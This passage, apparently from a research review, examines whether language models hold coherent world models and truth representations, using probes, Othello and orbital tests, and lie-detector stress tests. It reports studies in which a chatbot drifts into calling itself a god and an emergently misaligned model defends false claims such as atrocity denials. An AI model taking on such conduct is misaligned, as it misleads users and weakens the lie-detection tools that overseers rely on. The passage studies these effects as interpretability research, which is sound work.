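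The distinguishing score may also be a poor test of whether a model's map is correct. Two boards that differ by one disc are different states, but someone who saw both perfectly might reasonably guess that they have the same label. A model that represents the board square by square, as the probes indicate, would tend to make that guess. A low score for respecting state is harder to reconcile with a correct map, because that score compares identical boards.

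The transformer was also less likely to distinguish two boards if they had the same legal moves, with a distinguishing score of 0.46, compared with 0.63 for boards with different legal moves. When Vafa and colleagues trained a Mamba network, which has a different design, to output the whole board, it often got squares wrong but still produced a board with exactly the right legal moves. The network seems to recover enough of the board for the task it first learned.

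### Planets without gravity

Their best-known experiment is about the difference between Kepler and Newton. Kepler's ellipses predict where a planet will be. Newton's law also gives the force on it,

$$F = G\,\frac{m_1m_2}{r^2}$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the masses of the planet and its star and $r$ is the distance between them. Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on the coordinates of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions for new systems were nearly perfect, with an $R^2$ above 0.9999. But when they trained it further on quantities that depend on positions, velocities and masses, it often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for similar ones.

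The researchers then trained the model on 1% of the true forces in our solar system, and it predicted the rest badly. In a larger version of the experiment, with thousands of solar systems, they applied symbolic regression, a search for the formula that best fits a set of numbers, to the force the model predicted. They repeated the search on five samples of solar systems.

| Sample | Formula for the force, up to a constant |
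|---|---|
| 1 | $\big(\sin\big(1/\sin(r-0.24)\big)+1.45\big)\,/\,(1/r+m_2)$ |
| 2 | $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$ |
| 3 | $\cos(\sin(0.48/m_1))$ |
| 4 | $\sin(r+8569.2+1/m_1)$ |
| 5 | $\cos(\cos(e^{m_2}))$ |

Three of the five equations don't include the distance between the planet and its star, so they imply that the force stays the same however far apart the two are. A simple rule that looked up the two most similar known cases, using the true masses, positions and velocities, gave Newton's law in all five samples.

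The five formulas are good evidence that the model's predictions don't follow Newton's law, but weaker evidence that it holds five laws of its own. Symbolic regression always returns a formula, even for predictions that follow no simple rule. The comparison is also uneven, because a light planet's path around a heavy star hardly depends on the planet's mass, while the force on it does. The lookup rule received the masses, and the transformer had to do without them. Vafa and colleagues reduced this problem by including two force values from each test orbit in the training data. From one of them, the inverse-square law gives all the others:

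$$F(r)=F(r_1)\left(\frac{r_1}{r}\right)^2$$

The result from the test on our own solar system is more convincing. The predictions were still poor, even though the researchers had also scaled the forces so that the largest in each orbit was 1, which removes the effect of the planet's mass.

### Small models, single domains and partial maps

One reply is that these models are small and were trained on only one kind of data. A transformer trained only on coordinates may not need to represent force, since an ellipse predicts a planet's position just as well. Newton's law is useful because it also covers tides and falling objects. A large language model has been trained on text about all of these, so a failure in a small network may be weak evidence about large language models.

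Vafa and colleagues tried a small version of the force test on three general models among the best of 2025: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each prompt listed 450 positions of a planet, gave the force values for ten of them, labelled only "outcomes", and asked for the rest. Most of the predictions were poor. These models can state Newton's law, so the result suggests that they didn't recognise where it applied. But the test covered only five solar systems, the models received no further training, and each had to write out hundreds of numbers in one answer.

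The 2024 study tested eight general models on puzzles about three people in three seats, where a state is the set of seating arrangements that the clues still allow. GPT-4 solved every puzzle with complete clues but scored 0.21 on compression, which required it to give the same verdicts on five further statements after two sets of clues that lead to the same state. Moderately frequent errors would be enough to produce that score. If each verdict is right 84% of the time, independently of the others, two verdicts agree with probability $0.84^2+0.16^2\approx0.73$, and all five pairs agree with probability $0.73^5\approx0.21$. GPT-4 may therefore have had no coherent picture of the seats, or a coherent one that it used unreliably.

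The other reply is that a task may require only a partial map. A model that predicts legal moves gains nothing from representing a disc that can't affect them. This is a fair defence of the model as a predictor of moves, but the map will still fail on tasks that depend on the missing parts. A partial map is also hard to tell apart from a fractured one.

These measures also require fixed rules and a known state. *Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs* (2025) points out that they don't suit open-ended requests, which have no unique correct answer. It instead checks whether a model's responses are consistent with one another. Consistency is easier to test in a large model, but consistent responses can still be wrong.

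### Separating a wrong map from a lost position

A better test of a large general model would compare its errors with its ordinary unreliability. Take two routes to the same corner and ask the model the same questions after each, about legal turns, distances and which landmarks lie to the north. Let $d_{\text{routes}}$ be how often its answers disagree. Then describe one of the routes twice in different words, and let $d_{\text{rewording}}$ be how often the answers disagree in that case. The difference

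$$d_{\text{routes}}-d_{\text{rewording}}$$

measures how much the route itself matters when it shouldn't. If it is close to zero, even for long and roundabout routes, the model's mistakes are mostly slips. If it is large, the model's answers depend on how it got there.

One would run this test once with the streets of Manhattan, which the model has to remember from training, and once with an invented town whose complete map is in the prompt. Trouble in Manhattan alone would point to a faulty stored map, while trouble in both would point to a failure to keep track of position. One could then replace the activations that encode the current corner with those for another corner to test whether the different questions share one map. If they do, all the answers should change together, as Othello-GPT's moves did. If larger models passed while smaller ones failed, the reply about size would be right.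 If larger models gave better directions but the difference between routes stayed as large as before, their maps would not have improved.

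## Whether representations of truth survive changes of wording and conversation

If a model represents truth reliably, it should represent "Paris is in France" as true however the fact is phrased, and still do so after a long conversation. Researchers have tested truth more than any other concept, partly because a direction that reliably marked truth could be used to detect lies, by checking whether a model represents its own statement as false.

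### Three ways to look for truth

In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell collected simple true and false statements on six topics, including cities, animals and scientific facts. They recorded a model's activation at the last token of each statement, trained a small neural network to separate true from false, and tested it on a topic left out of its training. The network did better than guessing, so the activations held something related to truth that the topics shared. But the network had three hidden layers, and a probe like that can learn a lot by itself, which is the problem control tasks measure.

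Burns and colleagues had found a way to do without labels the year before. Their method, contrast-consistent search, completes each question with both answers, such as "Is Paris in France? Yes" and "Is Paris in France? No". Let $p^+$ and $p^-$ be the probabilities of being true that a probe gives the two versions. Exactly one version is true, so training minimises the average of

$$\mathcal L = \big(p^+ - (1-p^-)\big)^2 + \min(p^+,\,p^-)^2$$

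The first term penalises probabilities that don't add up to one. A probe that always outputs 0.5 would make this term zero, so the second term penalises that output. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0 + 0.25 = 0.25.

This method uses the coherence check from the Milky Way example as a training objective, so it has the same weakness. A probe can reach zero loss by tracking any property that exactly one version in each pair has. One such property is ending in "Yes", so Burns and colleagues first subtract the average "Yes" activation from the "Yes" versions and the average "No" activation from the "No" versions. A probe that confidently labels every true version false and every false version true also has zero loss, so someone still has to find out which end of the direction means "true".

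In their work on the "geometry of truth", Marks and Tegmark used labels but a much simpler probe. They took the average activation for true statements, subtracted the average for false ones, and used the difference as the direction. They argued that large models represent truth along a direction that stays the same across topics and tasks. This is a much stronger claim than saying that some classifier can separate a particular set of statements.

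### What one "not" does

Levinstein and Herrmann soon found that probes like Azaria and Mitchell's, trained on plain statements, failed on the same statements with a "not" added. A probe that detects truth should handle "Paris is not in Italy" as easily as "Paris is in France". If a probe instead detects whether two names belong together, it will get the negated sentences backwards, as Poulis and colleagues later saw in the early layers of Llama.

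Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, suspected that the problem lay in the model rather than the probe. They trained four kinds of probe on plain statements about six topics and tested them on negated versions of those statements.

| Model | Topics on which the probes carried over to negated statements |
|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, base and chat | 0 of 6 |
| Llama-2-13B, base and chat | 4 of 6 |
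| Llama-3.1-8B, base and instruct | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, base | 5 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, instruct | 6 of 6 |

In the stronger models, the choice of probe made almost no difference. Bao and colleagues conclude that weak models represent truth inconsistently and that simple probes are good enough for sufficiently capable models. In Llama-3.1-8B, probes trained on single statements also worked on pairs joined by "and" or "or", though they did noticeably worse with "or" on three topics. On a copy of that model with random weights, probes for true statements about animals had AUCs of 0.50 to 0.58, compared with 1.0 on the trained model.

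The trend with size supports the view that better models have clearer concepts, but the standard for success was low, since any AUC above 0.5 counted. Each model was also tested at only one layer, and in Poulis and colleagues' tests the result depended on the layer. Bao and colleagues picked the layer where true and false statements were furthest apart relative to their spread. In Llama-2-7B, this separation had a clear peak for only one topic, so another layer might have given better results.

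### Retraining the probe

Other changes of wording have given contradictory results. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) reports that, in models fine-tuned on wrong answers, an honesty direction had an AUC of at least 0.9997 on the original questions but 0.52 to 0.59 on rewordings. Replacing words with synonyms was enough to cause the drop. But *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports an AUC of 0.926 for a probe trained on original answers and tested on reworded answers to new questions. The second test was easier because its rewordings mostly put a phrase such as "Simply put" in front of the same answer.

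Both studies apply an already trained probe to new wording, so a failure could come from the probe rather than the model. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, avoided this ambiguity by altering a whole set of statements and training a new probe on the altered set. The same remedy applies to a mammal probe that fails on French.

They altered the statements in five ways. They added one to five typos, inserted stray punctuation, negated the statements, translated them into French and Spanish, and rearranged them into the word order of Yoda from *Star Wars* ("Much to learn, you still have"). They trained more than 2,000 probes on ten models from four families. Besides linear and non-linear probes, they used a measure called P(True), which shows the model six solved examples, asks whether a statement is (A) correct or (B) incorrect, and computes

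$$\tilde p_A = \frac{p_A}{p_A+p_B}$$

from the probabilities of the two letters.

For Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, all three methods had an AUC of at least 0.96 on Azaria and Mitchell's original statements. The AUC fell as the altered statements became less like ordinary text. Haller and colleagues measured this likeness by perplexity, which is high when a model finds a text hard to predict, and fitted a line through the AUCs of the different versions. The slope was −0.64 for P(True) and about −0.45 for both kinds of probe. A slope of zero would mean that the wording made no difference. For the non-linear probe, the slopes varied a great deal between models and sets of questions:

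| Model | Azaria and Mitchell's statements | TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | OpenBookQA (elementary science) | MMLU (exam questions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | −0.07 | −0.10 | −0.05 | 0.29 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.43 | −0.46 | −0.77 | −1.76 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | −1.53 | −2.22 | −1.77 | −5.30 |

Haller and colleagues describe the values in the table as standardised slopes. With a single predictor, an ordinary standardised slope equals the correlation and can't fall below −1, so these values must be on some other scale. They show whether the AUC rises or falls, but not by how much.

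The 70-billion-parameter model appears to be the most fragile, the reverse of the trend for negation, but this may be due to the probe. Wider activations give the probe more weights to fit to the same number of statements. If the larger model's representation of truth had collapsed, its own judgments should have collapsed too, but on Azaria and Mitchell's statements its slope for P(True) was −0.37, shallower than the smaller model's −0.64.

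On exam questions that the 8-billion-parameter model had answered correctly, the AUC was higher than on the full set, but it fell at least as steeply. For the non-linear probe, the slope was −0.67 on these questions and −0.53 on the full set. For P(True), the slopes were −0.67 and −0.59. So a correct answer to the standard version of a question doesn't guarantee a representation that survives a change of wording. But because the model gave those correct answers to the unaltered questions, the result doesn't show that it can still answer correctly when the representation has collapsed. Showing that would require checking its answers to the altered questions too.

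Negation hardly changed the AUC of the retrained probes. Haller and colleagues take this as a sign that Levinstein and Herrmann had found a fault in the trained probe, not in the representation. But the retraining experiment can't establish this, because a model that ignored the word "not" entirely would give the same result. It would represent "Paris is not in France" just as it represents "Paris is in France". Since negation flips every label, a new probe could reverse the old one's weights and score exactly as well. To rule this out, researchers have to train a single probe on plain and negated statements together, or train it on one kind and test it on the other, as Bao and colleagues did.

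Some of the remaining decline may come from the choice of layer. Haller and colleagues chose the best layer for the original statements and used it for all the altered ones. A model may need a few more layers to process a sentence full of typos, in which case the information would appear in a later layer than the one probed. Repeating the analysis with the best layer for each alteration would show how much of the decline comes from this delay.

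### Whether perplexity measures unfamiliarity

The claim that truth representations depend on resemblance to the training data also requires a measure of resemblance. For a text of $N$ tokens, perplexity is

$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\Big(-\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log P(u_i\mid u_{<i})\Big)$$

where $P(u_i\mid u_{<i})$ is the probability the model gives to token $i$ after reading the tokens before it. If a text has two tokens with probabilities 1/2 and 1/8, its perplexity is (1/2 × 1/8)^(−1/2) = 4. On average, the model was as unsure as someone choosing among four equally likely tokens.

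For most models, only the company that built them can check whether perplexity reflects how rare a text is in the training data. OLMo's data are public, so Haller and colleagues counted how often each sequence of six word pieces in the statements occurred there. Across 12 versions of the statements, the correlation between perplexity and these counts was −0.69. When they used the counts instead of perplexity, the AUC of both the non-linear probe and P(True) still fell as the text became rarer. This is decent support for perplexity as a rough measure of rarity.

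Unfamiliarity does not explain the drop in AUC for translated statements. Llama's perplexity was no higher on the French and Spanish statements than on the English ones, yet AUC fell by more than perplexity would predict. The cause could be weaker knowledge in those languages, or translation errors that made some labels wrong. Typos could also make labels wrong in English, because a few changed letters can turn Niger into Nigeria.

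Perplexity also averages over every token, while the truth of a statement may depend on one name. Stray commas throughout a long passage can change the average without touching that name, and a typo in the name can garble the fact while barely changing the average. The steepest declines by subject included high school history, where the questions were about ten times as long as those in sociology. Subjects with lower initial perplexity, which should be the familiar ones, were not more robust, although one would expect them to be if unfamiliarity were the main cause. A better test would have people write natural paraphrases of the same facts, some in common wording and some in rare wording, and compare those that keep the decisive words unchanged.

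### Statements that are neither true nor false to the model

All of these probes have only two answers, but a model may have no information about a statement at all. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, therefore distinguish three cases. If $\phi$ is a statement and $K$ is what the model has learned,

- $\phi$ is true to the model if $P(\phi\mid K)\ge\zeta$,
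- $\phi$ is false to the model if $P(\neg\phi\mid K)\ge\xi$,
- $\phi$ is neither if both probabilities fall short of their thresholds $\zeta$ and $\xi$.

A probe with only two answers has to label the third kind of statement true or false. Its labels also come from maps and reference books, not from the model. Bissau is not in Congo, but a model that never learned about Bissau may not represent that claim as either true or false. Most probes also read only the last token. The truth of "The city of Riga is in Latvia." is settled at "Latvia", and the model may not store it at the full stop.

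The researchers built datasets about cities, medicines and word meanings. For statements that are neither true nor false, they used invented names, as in "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate". They then trained three linear probes, for "true", "false" and "neither", and combined them. The probes take every token as input and learn which ones carry the information. On 16 models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, the combined probe worked better than the usual two-way probes, which often confidently classified statements about invented cities as true or false. This is a serious fault in a lie detector, because it would label claims true or false even when the model has no information about them.

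The invented names are also a weakness, because a probe could do well on the third class by detecting strange words rather than the model's lack of evidence. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad say the class needs more natural examples, such as events that happened after the model's training ended. Real but obscure villages would also help, because their names look ordinary.

They also found that the "true" and "false" directions were not opposites, and infer that models don't represent truth and falsehood symmetrically. That doesn't follow, because the way they trained the probes can produce the same result. Imagine a model with one axis for truth and another for familiarity. Place known truths at (1, 1), known falsehoods at (−1, 1) and unknown statements at (0, −1). The direction that best separates truths from the other two groups is (2, 1), and the one that best separates falsehoods is (−2, 1).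 Their cosine is

$$\frac{2\cdot(-2)+1\cdot1}{\sqrt5\,\sqrt5} = -0.6$$

instead of −1, even though truth lies on a single axis and is perfectly symmetrical. Each probe leans towards familiarity because it also has to exclude the unknown statements. What the study does establish is that a model's activations distinguish at least three groups, and that a two-way probe mishandles one of them.

Steering gave some evidence that the model uses the new "true" direction. Moving an activation along this direction changed the probability of a sentence's correct ending more than the probability of a random ending of the same length. The effect was nearly three times as large as with the simple difference of averages. However, an older probe that did poorly on new topics had almost as large an effect.

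### Truth over the course of a conversation

Unlike a typo, a conversation can change the context before a statement without changing the statement itself. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied the effect of such changes, mainly in Gemma 3 27B. They appended a yes-or-no question to a conversation, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No", and recorded the activation at the answer. They then scored both activations with a linear probe trained on general questions.

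Let $\phi(q,a)$ be the probe's score for answer $a$ to question $q$, before any conversion into a probability. With $a^+$ for the correct answer and $a^-$ for the wrong one, the margin is

$$\text{margin} = \sum_q \big[\phi(q,a^+) - \phi(q,a^-)\big]$$

In an invented example, the first question is whether sound can travel through the vacuum of space, and the second is whether the Earth is larger than the Sun. The correct answer to both is "No".

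| | Score for "No" | Score for "Yes" | Contribution to the margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound, before the conversation | 3 | −2 | 5 |
| Earth, before the conversation | 2 | −2 | 4 |
| Sound, after the conversation | −1 | 2 | −3 |
| Earth, after the conversation | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The margin falls from 9 to −2, so the correct answers now score lower overall than the incorrect ones, although the probe still ranks the answers to the second question correctly. Like the AUC, the margin doesn't change when all the answers' scores shift equally, but such a shift could make a lie detector with a fixed threshold misclassify answers. A mild shift of this kind occurred in one of the conversations.

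The first test was a short exchange in which the user declares "opposite day" and the model gives two absurd answers, such as that the Fortune 500 companies are based in Antarctica. The probe's margin for general science questions turned negative, and so did the margin of a similar probe for ethics. Lampinen and colleagues didn't conclude that the model now believed the opposite of everything, because the probe had probably learned which answer the model is supposed to give, which is normally the true one. They therefore trained a new probe on questions with and without the opposite-day exchange, so that it had to find a direction marking the correct answer in both.

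The researchers then tested this sturdier probe on two longer conversations. In one, a chatbot discusses whether it is conscious, and in the other, it talks about the spiritual power of chakras and ends up describing itself as a god. They replayed both scripts to Gemma as though it had written the chatbot's lines. The margin for general questions stayed positive throughout, but the margin for questions on the conversation's topic became negative in both. The same happened when they had Gemma itself conduct the conversation about consciousness.

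Gemma's own answers changed in a similar way. The table shows the percentage it got right.

| Questions about | No conversation | Opposite day | Consciousness | Chakras |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0 | 11.8 | 95.0 | 95.0 |
| What kind of system the model is | 90.0 | 26.7 | 86.7 | 63.3 |
| Consciousness | 86.4 | 45.5 | 36.4 | – |
| Chakras | 77.8 | – | – | 0 |

The contrast between general and topical questions rules out the simplest explanation, that a long conversation makes the probe worse on everything. The contrast isn't absolute, because a model that has just described itself as a god also becomes less accurate about what it is. The topical sets seem to be small, since the percentages are consistent with 22 questions on consciousness and 9 on chakras. The answer key for consciousness is also open to dispute, because it treats "No" as the factual answer to whether the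 model has subjective experiences. The researchers added the questions on chakras for this reason.

The 12-billion-parameter Gemma showed a similar reversal, while the 4-billion-parameter version changed little, perhaps because it follows long conversations less well. Contrast-consistent search did worse than the supervised probe. Of 100 runs, 70 found a direction that classified general questions well with no preceding conversation. After a long conversation, many of those 70 directions did worse than chance even on general questions. Steering also became unreliable. Adding a vector that normally pushes Gemma towards "Yes" pushed it towards "No" after the conversation about chakras, although it worked as usual after the one about consciousness.

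### A changed belief or a changed role

The conversation may have changed which statements the model represents as true. Alternatively, the probe's direction may track the opinions of the character the model is playing. In ordinary use, that character is a truthful assistant whose opinions match the truth, so the probe's results can't show which of them the direction tracks.

Lampinen and colleagues favour the second reading, for good reasons. In one script, two copies of a model argue about whether they are conscious, and the representation swings back and forth depending on which copy is speaking, which a belief would be unlikely to do. Science-fiction stories with equally false claims had much less effect, perhaps because a story doesn't require the model to speak as a character who believes the claims. And when the user ended the chakra conversation by asking for a review and the chatbot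 criticised its own replies, the margin moved partway back.

If the role reading is correct, the facts should still be readable somewhere in the model while it plays a character. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 15 characters, including a flat-earther and a medieval physician. The first test used false answers from the characters and true answers from the ordinary assistant. A probe could separate these by detecting which instructions preceded the answer, so the second test placed both true and false answers after the character's instructions. The third test required answers in square brackets and paired a correct sum in round brackets with a wrong sum in square brackets. The table gives the AUC for some of the probes on Llama 3.3 70B.

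| Training data for the probe | Each answer after its own instructions | Both after the character's | Correct sum in the wrong brackets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts stated by the assistant | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| True and false replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
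| Facts, plus orders to answer wrongly | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

In the last column, the first four probes rank the wrong sum higher because it follows the instructions. They therefore detect obedience at least partly, which explains much of the trouble. The fifth probe, von Klinski and colleagues' own, was trained partly on cases where the model is told to answer wrongly, which separates truth from obedience. It should therefore pass the third test, but it also does best with characters it never saw in training. So some direction marks what the ordinary assistant takes to be true even while the model speaks as someone else. That direction may still track another property that correlates with truth. On Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe passed the bracket test and two similar ones almost perfectly, yet had an AUC of 0.171 when both answers followed the character's instructions.

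Behaviour can also help to separate the readings. Someone who believes a claim defends it when challenged and reasons from it later. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) tested this in models playing historical figures such as Darwin, using claims that the figure would have accepted but that are false today. Llama 3.3 70B, fine-tuned to play these figures, stood by such claims only 14% of the time after the prompt "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." It reasoned from them 35% of the time. Fine-tuning raised the claims' scores in the model's representation of truth by only 0.05, on a scale where 0 is the average for false statements and 1 is the average for true ones. Prompting alone also left this representation nearly unchanged.

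For comparison, they tested a version of the model with emergent misalignment, which is broadly harmful behaviour that develops after training on narrow bad examples such as poor medical advice. This version stood by 56% of its false claims and reasoned from 82% of them, and its score for falsehoods such as denials of historical atrocities rose by 0.28. This pattern is closer to what a change of belief would look like, and none of the lighter ways of inducing a role produced it. The results of a deeper form of character training fell in between. The model trained this way behaved similarly to the misaligned one, standing by 62% of its false claims and reasoning from 70%, but its score for the same kind of falsehoods rose by only 0.12.

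These results favour the role reading for characters set up by an instruction, but they don't settle it for conversations that drift, because neither study tested any. Both lines of work used Gemma 3 27B, where the probe from von Klinski and colleagues kept an AUC of 0.9 or above with characters. Someone could train the same probe on that model and apply it at the end of the replayed conversation about chakras. If it still ranked the correct answers higher, the reversed direction would have been tracking the role, and the model would still represent which answers are correct.

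If this probe reversed too, the cause could be a changed belief or another property that nobody has separated from truth, and only the model's behaviour could show which. After the same conversation, a tester could tell the model to drop the role and ask what a friend with chest pain should do. If the model had only been playing a part, it should send the friend to a doctor. If it had come to believe in healing through chakras, that belief should affect its advice even though the question doesn't mention chakras, and the model should defend the advice when challenged.

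## When the representation is right and the answer is wrong

After the conversation about chakras, Gemma's answers and its probe scores both went wrong. In the fourth case from the beginning, only the answer is wrong: the marker is correctly on for whales, but the model still writes that the whale is a fish. The readout is the later computation that turns a representation into an answer. If the activations for whales and trout don't differ in the relevant way, the representation has failed, and the later layers lack the information to tell the two animals apart. If the activations do differ and the model still writes "fish", the readout has failed, and a different prompt or a small correction might fix it.

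To tell whether a model fails to represent a concept or represents it but answers wrong, one can score a probe and the model's answers on the same examples. Accuracy is a poor score here because a model that always says "fish" gets 50% on a test where "fish" is the right answer half the time, whether it can't tell the animals apart or can but strongly prefers that word.

### Sensitivity and bias

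Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study human judgment, separates these two possibilities. Suppose a model has to decide whether a person or an AI wrote a text. The hit rate $H$ is the share of AI texts that it calls AI, and the false-alarm rate $F$ is the share of human texts that it calls AI. Its sensitivity is

$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

The function $z$ converts a proportion into a position on a bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle. A hit rate of 0.84 gives 0.99 and a false-alarm rate of 0.16 gives −0.99, so $d'$, the difference between them, is about 2.0.

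| Invented judge | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | $d'$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even-handed | 0.84 | 0.16 | 2.0 |
| Biased towards "AI" | 0.977 | 0.50 | 2.0 |
| Biased and unable to tell | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0 |
| Backwards | 0.16 | 0.84 | −2.0 |

In the theory's standard version, each text produces some amount of evidence for "AI", and the judge answers "AI" when the evidence exceeds a threshold. The judge in the second row has the same evidence as the one in the first but a lower threshold, which raises both rates without changing $d'$. In the last row, the false-alarm rate is above the hit rate, which no threshold can produce if AI texts give more evidence for "AI" on average than human texts do. The negative $d'$ therefore means that human texts produced more evidence for "AI" on average than AI texts did.

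Language models often give the same word to nearly every text, and then the two rates reveal very little. The probabilities behind the word still vary, so one can use the score

$$s = \log P(\text{"AI"}) - \log P(\text{"human"})$$

and compute its AUC. The conversion is $d' = \sqrt2\,z(\text{AUC})$, by which an AUC of 0.92 corresponds to a $d'$ of 2, and anything below 0.5 comes out negative.

### A threshold in the wrong place

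The mildest readout failure is a pure bias toward one answer. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) asked the smallest Qwen3 model, with 0.6 billion parameters, whether the conclusions of 1,200 arguments followed. The model answered "YES" every time, although half the conclusions were invalid, each differing from a valid one by a single change of meaning.

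A linear probe, tested on logical structures absent from its training data, separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUC of 0.964. The model's own score, its preference for "YES" minus its preference for "NO", had an AUC of 0.887, a $d'$ of about 1.7. The scores were in roughly the right order, but all were above zero, so the model always preferred "YES". Subtracting one fixed number from every score raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. Putting four worked examples in the prompt had almost the same effect, mostly by moving the scores back to around zero. In the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3, the two AUCs were closer, at 0.989 for the probe and 0.980 for the model's own score.

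Villuri and colleagues conclude that most of the "hidden knowledge" in this setting was not hidden, and that researchers should check the answer probabilities before reporting a successful probe. Part of the probe's success also came from conclusions that looked false on their own. A probe without the premises reached 0.817, compared with 0.962 for the matched probe with them. When the invalid conclusion only swapped who did what to whom, the probe without premises fell to 0.592 while the one with them still reached 0.915, so the model does represent something about whether the argument is valid.

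A shifted threshold doesn't explain all of their results. When they asked for "B" if the conclusion followed and "A" if it didn't, the 4-billion-parameter model's score had an AUC of 0.03 with one order of the options. The score separated the two cases almost perfectly but with the sign reversed, so moving the threshold can't correct the answers.

### Whether models represent that their own answers are wrong

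The arguments had one-word answers, but in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) let four versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B answer freely. They trained probes to predict whether each answer was correct. Earlier work had mostly probed the last token of the answer or of the question. They instead probed the tokens that determine whether the answer is correct, such as "Hartford" in "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city".

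For the instruction-tuned Mistral on trivia questions, the probe's AUC was 0.85 at the answer and 0.71 at the last token, while the best score computed from the output probabilities reached 0.75. On arithmetic, the probe reached 0.92 at the answer and 0.74 at the last token, compared with 0.71 for the probabilities. The probe's advantage was much smaller for the instruction-tuned Llama on trivia, at 0.83 against 0.79 for the probabilities.

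These probes failed to carry over between tasks that need different skills, such as recalling facts and judging the sentiment of a review. Orgad and colleagues take this to mean that models encode several notions of correctness and no universal one. They also report that a model's activations can be used to pick out the right answer to a question the model consistently answers wrongly. This is a stronger claim than detecting errors, since activations could show that an answer is likely to be wrong without showing which answer is right. Some of the signal seems to be of this weaker kind, because the Mistral probe already reached 0.76 on trivia at the end of the question, before the model had started its answer.

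*Inside-Out* (2025) sets a stricter standard. A model has hidden knowledge of a set of facts only if some score computed from its internals ranks candidate answers better than *every* score computed from its output probabilities, by a clear margin. Nobody can try every score, so the strength of a claim of hidden knowledge depends on which alternatives its supporters have tested. Those alternatives should include scores based on the visible text. When Villuri and colleagues had models write out conclusions, ten simple features of the text, such as length and completeness, predicted correctness with an AUC of 0.947 for the 4-billion-parameter model, compared with 0.818 for a probe. The models mostly failed by writing fragments, which a reader can see without examining the internals. Errors may be harder to spot in answers to trivia questions, where a wrong city looks much like the right one.

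### Judging who wrote a German text

Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, asked six open-weight base models with 4 to 12 billion parameters, and their post-trained versions, whether a person or an AI had written a German text. Their answers were often worse than chance. The texts came from three collections that paired human texts with AI-written counterparts: 300 chat messages cut to 25 words, 103 newspaper segments, and 238 summaries of textbook chapters. Students wrote the human chat messages, which had never been published.

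The table shows $d'$ for the answers before and after post-training, with the same prompt, and the typical probe for comparison.

| | Chat messages | Newspaper segments | Textbook summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | −0.21 → −0.72 | 0.48 → −0.34 | 0.01 → −0.49 |
| Gemma 3 12B | −0.36 → −0.81 | −0.02 → 0.07 | 1.64 → 0.68 |
| Qwen3 8B | −0.68 → −0.80 | −0.36 → −1.01 | 0.55 → −0.02 |
| OLMo 2 7B | −0.07 → 0.28 | −0.14 → −0.45 | −0.12 → −0.44 |
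| Apertus 1.5 8B | −0.23 → −0.70 | 0.07 → −0.07 | 0.43 → −0.04 |
| OLMo 3 7B Think | −0.05 → −0.05 | 0.60 → 0.04 | 0.01 → 0.39 |
| Probe (median) | 1.35 | 2.66 | 3.70 |

After post-training, the larger Gemma had a $d'$ of −0.81 on the chats, which means it scored a random AI message as more AI-like than a random human message only about 28% of the time.

Post-training lowered sensitivity by 0.34 on average (95% confidence interval 0.11 to 0.56), and the average fell in all six model families. Results for individual combinations of model and collection are less dependable. Across three wordings of the prompt, sensitivity fell by 0.29 on average, but it fell with every wording in only 8 of the 18 combinations.

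To test whether bias and sensitivity are separate, Laubrock also told the models that 20% or 80% of the texts were AI-written. This shifted the threshold a great deal wherever it could move, while $d'$ changed by only 0.14 on average and in no consistent direction. Raising the stated share from 20% to 80% changes the odds from 1:4 to 4:1, so an ideal judge would add $\ln 16$, about 2.8, to every score. The base models added 0.2 to 1.4, and five of the six post-trained models added 3.7 to 10.9.

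The probes detected largely vocabulary and style, so they don't show that the models have a concept of AI authorship and fail to use it. A classifier that only counted words had a $d'$ of 1.73 on the chats, which is better than the median probe. A probe on the input embeddings, before any layer had processed them, reached 1.48. The cues also differ between collections, so they don't meet the standard of crispness for a single concept. Probes trained on the newspaper segments ranked the chats backwards in the Gemma and Qwen models.

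A negative $d'$ can therefore come from a fixed rule that works for some texts but not others. Most of the post-trained models treated long words, nouns and adjectives as signs of AI. In the chats, where current AI models had imitated a group of friends, those features were slightly more typical of the students. Laubrock suspects that the models rely on an outdated stereotype of how AI writes, though his analysis is correlational. Adding sixteen labelled examples to the prompt improved most of the models' scores, but the post-trained model still did worse than its base model in all five comparisons.

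### Negated statements, where post-training helped

Laubrock used public statements whose truth others can check, such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China." Truth is a better test than authorship because counting words won't reveal it. In every model, probes at the last position of the prompt had a $d'$ at or near 4.54, the highest that 748 pairs of statements allow.

| | Answers, base model | Answers, after post-training |
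|---|---|---|
| Apertus 1.5 8B | −0.88 | 4.54 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.80 | 3.10 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.06 | 3.46 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.97 | 4.54 |
| Qwen3 8B | 4.54 | 4.54 |
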